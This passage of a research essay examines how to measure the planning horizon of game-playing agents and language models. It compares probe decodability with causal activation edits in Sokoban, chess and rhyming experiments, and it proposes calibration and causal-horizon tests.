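In Hero, we can log the depth of the search before each move, but that depth doesn't affect the score. In Sokoban, the network solves 85% of levels without any search, so it must already contain much of what it needs. A probe of that network might correctly decode 20 future moves from an agent that searches only 3 moves deep, because the log records only the search's depth and the network may look further ahead by itself. This is a particular concern with the Sokoban agent because Hamrick and colleagues built its dynamics function from a DRC(3,1), the same kind of network that learns to plan without a search. Each simulated move could therefore include some planning that the log doesn't count.

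Researchers can measure how search depth affects individual decisions by searching the same position with limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 moves and recording the limit at which the chosen move stops changing. If 30% of choices changed between limits of 1 and 3 but only 2% changed between 5 and 10, most decisions would depend on the first few moves, however deep the full search went.

### A calibration test

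None of these studies compares a probe's horizon with a logged search depth, and there seems to be no published calibration of this kind. The test would be fairly simple, but the choice of agent matters. MuZero computes its root state before the search begins, so a probe on the root would get the same activations whether the search then went 1 move deep or 10. The states further down the tree belong to moves that the program has already listed. Thinker is a better choice because the network that chooses its real action receives the search results as input. That input is mainly returns and statistics, so it isn't obvious in advance how much of the imagined line the network's activations will contain.

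The test could go as follows:

1. Train Thinker agents on Sokoban with maximum depths of 1, 3, 5 and 10, several for each depth, and give them all the same number of imagined steps. The number has to be large enough for the deepest agents to complete several lines.
2. Run all the agents on the same levels, and log the imagined line with the highest return before each real action. Keep only the decisions where this line reached the maximum depth and the agent played its first move.
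3. Read the network's activations after the last imagined step, and train a separate probe for each move of the logged line. For moves beyond the maximum depth, use the agent's real later moves as labels.
4. Train the same probes on activations from before the first imagined step. Their score is the floor, because it reflects what the network could tell from the board before searching.
5. Compute the corrected score at each lag and find the horizon with a criterion chosen beforehand.

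If the agent's next move has a lag of 0, a line of 10 moves ends at a lag of 9. The table shows what a well-calibrated probe would return and two ways a probe could fail. The numbers in the last two columns are invented.

| Maximum depth | Correct horizon | Probe that reads mostly the level | Probe that loses later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
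| 10 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

An estimate that stays at 12 would mean that the floor had failed to remove what can be inferred from the board. An estimate that levels off at 3 could mean that the probe is too weak, or that the network keeps only the start of the line because it will search again before the next move. Replacing the learned model with the real game would at least rule out model errors as the reason. Researchers should also report the horizon for the agent's real moves at every lag, because an agent that revises its plan after each search could have a perfectly decodable 10-move plan and follow only the first 3 moves.

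Passing the test would support using the probe only for plans of a similar form. Thinker imagines its actions in order, which suits probes indexed by time, but they do poorly on the DRC. The 50-step Sokoban estimate relies on probes indexed by square, and running that type of probe on the same Thinker agents would show whether those probes also recover the known depth.

The need for a standard is clearest where the estimates are longest. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained a recurrent agent without a world model to find food on a 96 × 96 grid, and decoded its future position with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They take this as a strong sign of planning. However, their decoder was a recurrent network, and they had trained the agent to keep track of where it was. An agent that lingers around a patch of food will also often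 be near its present position 50 steps later. If the same decoder also returned 50 steps for an agent in that environment that searched 5 moves ahead and had no longer plan, the figure would reflect the decoder and the foraging task more than planning.

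## Testing whether the decoded future drives behaviour

A probe can decode a future move even if the agent doesn't use that information to make decisions. For example, a network might represent the walls of a corridor in enough detail for a probe to predict which way a box will travel, but use other information to choose each push. To test whether the network uses the decoded information, researchers change the activations and watch what the agent does.

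A decodable horizon can be longer or shorter than the distance over which a network uses information about the future, because probes can decode information the network doesn't use and miss information it does. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract grid puzzles. Linear probes decoded many facts about each puzzle, but removing the directions the probes had found often harmed performance no more than removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could decode the count from the activations for the objects, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

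### Editing a planned move

Suppose a probe on DRC(3,3) predicts that a box will leave its square to the right, and a researcher wants the network to plan "up" instead. The probe's score for "up" is *h* · *p*, where *h* is the list of activations and *p* the probe's weights for that answer. Taufeeque and colleagues change the plan as follows:

1. They choose a target score α for "up". If *h* · *p* is already at least α, they leave that score alone.
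2. Otherwise they replace *h* with *h*′ = *h* + *p* (α − *h* · *p*)/‖*p*‖², which raises the score to exactly α.
3. They set the scores for "down", "left", "right" and "never" to zero.
4. They let the agent act and check whether the box goes up.

The formula in step 2 gives the smallest change that reaches the target, because moving *h* at right angles to *p* would alter the activations without affecting the score. In an example with two activations, where *h* = (1, 1), *p* = (3, 4) and α = 30, the score starts at 7 and has to rise by 23. Since ‖*p*‖² = 25, the edit adds 23/25 of *p*, giving *h*′ = (3.76, 4.68) and a score of 30.

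The target score matters because a weak edit does nothing and a very strong one makes the agent act at random. Taufeeque and colleagues tried several values for each probe and kept the one that worked best. They tested the edits on hard Boxoban levels:

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
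| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average causal effect is the share of edits that the agent followed. The agent seemed not to follow edits that would have caused an obvious deadlock, such as pushing a box against a wall when the box would later have to move away from it. For the best-case figure, the researchers therefore tried all three alternatives to the planned direction and counted a success if the agent followed at least one of them without such a deadlock.

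Allowing three attempts raises the success rate whatever causes the failures. If each box edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work 1 − 0.507³ = 87% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% observed. The same calculation gives 19.8% for agent directions, 15.6% for the next box and 13.2% for the next target, all within a percentage point of the reported figures. The rise from average to best case is therefore weak evidence that avoiding deadlocks explains the failures. Counting how often the agent followed the edits that would not have caused a deadlock would test that explanation directly.

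A probe can decode an agent's future steps well even when the decoded information has little effect on what the agent does. The probe for the next box has a slightly higher F1 than the one for agent directions, but edits based on either rarely work. Edits based on the agent-direction probe succeed 7.1% of the time. This is far below the 25% expected if the edits made the agent choose at random among its four moves, so the agent mostly acts as it would have without them.

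One reason may be that the agent's path depends on the plan for the boxes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network copies planned box pushes into the channels for the agent's own moves, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. If a researcher edits only the agent's direction, the edited direction conflicts with the box plan.

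### Steering a whole route

Bush and colleagues tried to make their agent take a longer route than necessary. They designed 25 levels of each of two types, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can move the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without interference, the agent takes the short route.

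This edit is cruder than the one above and doesn't aim for a particular score. To make the network represent a square as "never", the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at that square. They did this along the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the appropriate direction until the agent or the box had passed that point. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

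| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes matter because they succeeded surprisingly often. Their results varied widely in Agent-Shortcut levels, where the standard deviation across five random probes was between 33 and 38 points, so some must have worked on a large share of the levels. Disturbing every square of the short path may be enough to make the agent avoid it. The trained probes did better at every layer, though by only 25 points for boxes at layer 1.

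Editing agent directions steered the agent more easily than editing box directions in these levels, but had little effect in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the levels and edits probably explain most of this discrepancy. In Agent-Shortcut levels the agent is walking towards the boxes, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Both routes also lead to a solution, so following the edit adds only a few steps, while an arbitrary change of direction on a hard level may prevent a solution. Bush and colleagues also edit many squares at once. When they left out the "never" edits, success fell much further for the agent's path than for the box's route.

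They also used edits to help the agent. In the Cutoff levels, which the agent always fails without thinking time, they marked the corridor entrance as a square it would step onto on its way in, as if its plan already reached back that far. With this edit, the agent could solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The edit worked well at layer 2, where editing the direction of the nearby box did no better than using random probes. At layer 3, editing the box's direction worked much better than editing the agent's path. A causal test at a single layer can therefore miss an effect.

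### Measuring a causal horizon

Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square that the box, target or agent occupied at the time, so their edits test the next push of a box. They did not test whether the network uses the direction it has stored for a square that the box will reach 30 steps later. The 82.5% for box directions, even combined with the 50-step figure, therefore does not show that a 50-step plan controls the agent.

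Bush and colleagues edited squares further along the route, including up to three on the long route in some experiments, but they edited these squares together and scored the route as a whole. Their results therefore don't show how the effect changes with distance. The corridor edit comes closer to testing this, because it marks a square that the agent will enter only after moving the box, and it changes how the agent moves the box. However, that square is only a few steps ahead. In chess, patching experiments have covered later moves, with effects that depend on the type of puzzle.

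A causal horizon could refer to either of two effects. Changing the plan for step *k* might change only what the agent does at step *k*, or it might also change what the agent does before then. Work on language models treats the second effect as necessary for planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a definition in which a feature that encodes a future word must influence the words leading up to it as well as the word itself. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), tested for the effect on earlier words by steering language models towards a different rhyme. Steering changed the earlier words of the line more than ordinary random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

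For Sokoban, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Build levels in which a box's route forks *k* steps from the start and both branches lead to a solution. Make a set of levels for each of several values of *k*, such as 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50. On an ordinary board, a fork 50 steps away would probably have to be on the route of the last box.
2. Let the network think until the probe decodes a complete route, and discard the levels where it doesn't, since they have no plan to edit.
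3. Change the planned direction at the fork to the other branch. Change the squares beyond it too, so that the new plan is consistent.
4. Make the edit once, let the agent play, and record whether the box takes the new branch and whether any earlier action changes.
5. Repeat with random edits of the same size. The causal effect at lag *k* is

*E*(*k*) = *F*(*k*) − *R*(*k*),

where *F*(*k*) is the share of levels in which the box takes the new branch after the real edit, and *R*(*k*) is the share after a random one.

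Plotting *E*(*k*) against *k* would give a causal counterpart to the accuracy curve. The causal horizon would be the largest lag at which *E*(*k*) met a criterion chosen in advance.

*E*(*k*) could fall steeply even if the agent followed every edit that survived, because the network receives the board again at every step and can repair its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one. If the network had a 5% chance of overwriting the edit at each step, the edit would survive 10 steps about 60% of the time and 50 steps about 8%. Researchers could check for this by probing the fork again just before the box arrives. If the edited direction is still there and the agent doesn't follow it, the network isn't using what the probe decodes. If the edit has disappeared, the network has replanned.

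Testing for effects on earlier actions requires different levels, because an agent has no reason to change its first push if both branches begin with it. The corridor levels of Bush and colleagues would suit this test. A researcher could edit the plan at the far end of corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long and check whether the agent then pushes the box at the entrance out of the way.

Nobody seems to have published a curve like this for a game-playing agent. The nearest results come from language models that write rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* probed activations at the end of the first line, on average eight tokens before the rhyme that ends the second, and could decode the rhyme there in many models. It then replaced these activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%,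 which is wide because the experiment covered only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. They kept relying on the last word of the first line instead of the rhyme information that was decodable at the line break.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested the same edits at two points across 8,640 lines written by smaller language models. The edits left the rhyme unchanged at the line break but redirected it at the point where the model wrote the rhyming word. On a plot of *E*(*k*), the effect for these models would be clear at *k* = 0 and absent a whole line earlier. That rules out a long causal horizon for the directions the researchers tested, but not a plan stored in a form their method couldn't detect.

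### Two stores with different ranges

Researchers can also read a DRC plan without a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 memory channels of DRC(3,3), 32 in each layer. Each channel has one value for every square. In 20 of them, a strong value on a square means that a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. The remaining 37 mark objects such as targets, encode the next action, or have no clear meaning.

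By AUC, short-term channels predict moves well up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels do so from about 10 steps until the end of the episode. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term. Four other separately trained networks also developed both kinds. To label the channels in those networks automatically, the researchers required an AUC above 0.95. That is a high score, but moves at any one lag are rare. If only one of 64 squares is correct, about three of the others would typically still score higher at an AUC of 0.95.

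The two stores let the network plan different pushes from the same square. Suppose the agent will soon push one box right from a square and, much later, push another box down from it. The short-term "right" channel stores the first push and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel stores the second. Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term "down" channel. The standard probe target covers only the first push.

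To test whether the agent needs these channels, the researchers erased the channels' stored values at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board and the other channels. This removes a channel's stored information but still lets the channel function.

| Channels erased | Number | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
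| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The last row is best compared with the middle one, which erases the same number of channels, since erasing more channels would be expected to do more harm. Erasing path channels does about four times as much harm as erasing other channels. The agent therefore relies on plans it has stored, but the test does not show how much of the harm comes from losing the distant part of those plans. Erasing the long-term and short-term channels separately, in equal numbers, would show this.

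One experiment does treat the two stores separately. When a planned route runs into a wall, the channel's value at the wall becomes negative, and negative values then spread back along the route and erase it. The researchers found moments where a planned square next to a negative value had lost more than half its strength in one step, and they made that value positive. This stopped the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values. The network therefore uses the long-term store to revise its plan. However, the experiment measured the activation on the next square, not the agent's moves.

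The researchers also edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the probe | 20.7% |

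They conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, because probes weight both the path channels and channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence is strong for agent directions, where editing the channels works more than twice as often as editing with the probe. For boxes the gap is under 4 points and the margins of error overlap, so the box probe seems to have found much the same representation as the manual inspection. The most effective edits are to channels that predict only the next action, so a strong causal effect, like a high probe score, is evidence of a long horizon only if researchers measure it at a long lag.

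Because directions compete only in the short-term channels, one could say that the network has a settled plan for about 10 steps and a provisional one for up to 50 or so. A single horizon does not capture this difference between the two stores. A probe that reads every channel can use whichever store is more informative at each lag, so its accuracy may stay nearly flat as one takes over from the other. The 10-step boundary is approximate, and the long-term store may extend beyond 50 steps, since that is the longest lag in the labelling rule.

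The separate short-term and long-term channels would also complicate the causal experiment. An edit for a push 30 steps away should go into the long-term channels, since the short-term ones may be holding an earlier push from the same square. A probe's weights mix the two kinds of channel, so an edit based on them could fail at long lags because it changed the wrong channels. Researchers could avoid this by plotting *E*(*k*) separately for edits to each kind.

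### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

Information that a network uses may still not determine what it does. For example, Sandmann and colleagues identified 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer of Leela's policy network finds the winning move but the full network plays a different one.

The researchers first checked whether look-ahead had failed in the forgotten puzzles. As in solved puzzles, probes could decode the third move, and patching its target square had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting attention head L12H12's link between that square and the first move's target square had a larger effect than cutting all the head's other links. They then looked at puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the winning move was still in first place one layer before the end. Cutting the link removed the move from first place in 29.9%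 of these puzzles. In the other 70%, it stayed first, supported by other look-ahead routes or simpler features of the position.

The network usually replaces the winning move with a safer one. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of a forcing one. To measure the change across layers, the researchers used terms from the chess engine Stockfish 8 that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each term on average. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and late layers increasingly favoured safe ones.

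Sandmann and colleagues then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. The best version made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The edited network also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random edits of the same kind had much smaller effects. They conclude that learned preferences for safe play override the solutions that look-ahead finds.

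This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit's effect is not specific to forgotten solutions. Making a player bolder should help with puzzles that reward sacrifices, whether or not it had already found the answer. The edited network solved a larger share of the forgotten puzzles, 62.4% on the general set, which suggests that having found the solution earlier does help. Those puzzles may also have been easier, and comparing puzzles of equal difficulty would address that.

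The training objective doesn't explain the failures. Leela's developers train the policy network to imitate the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play the solution. The preference for safety probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

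Neither the chess probes' score nor the Sokoban probes' score directly measures both what a network plans and what it does. The chess probes predict the best line, so they can score well on moves the network will never make. In a forgotten puzzle, for example, a probe can correctly detect two plies of look-ahead even though the network plays a different line. The Sokoban probes predict the agent's own behaviour, so an overridden plan would count as an error and make the horizon look shorter.

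A causal test can mislead in the same way if it measures only probabilities. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting the link in L12H12 lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The move's log odds fell by about 1.8, which would count as a large effect in the chess experiments, but the network would not have played the move in either case. A study that uses a causal horizon to describe behaviour should therefore report how often each edit changes the move the agent plays.
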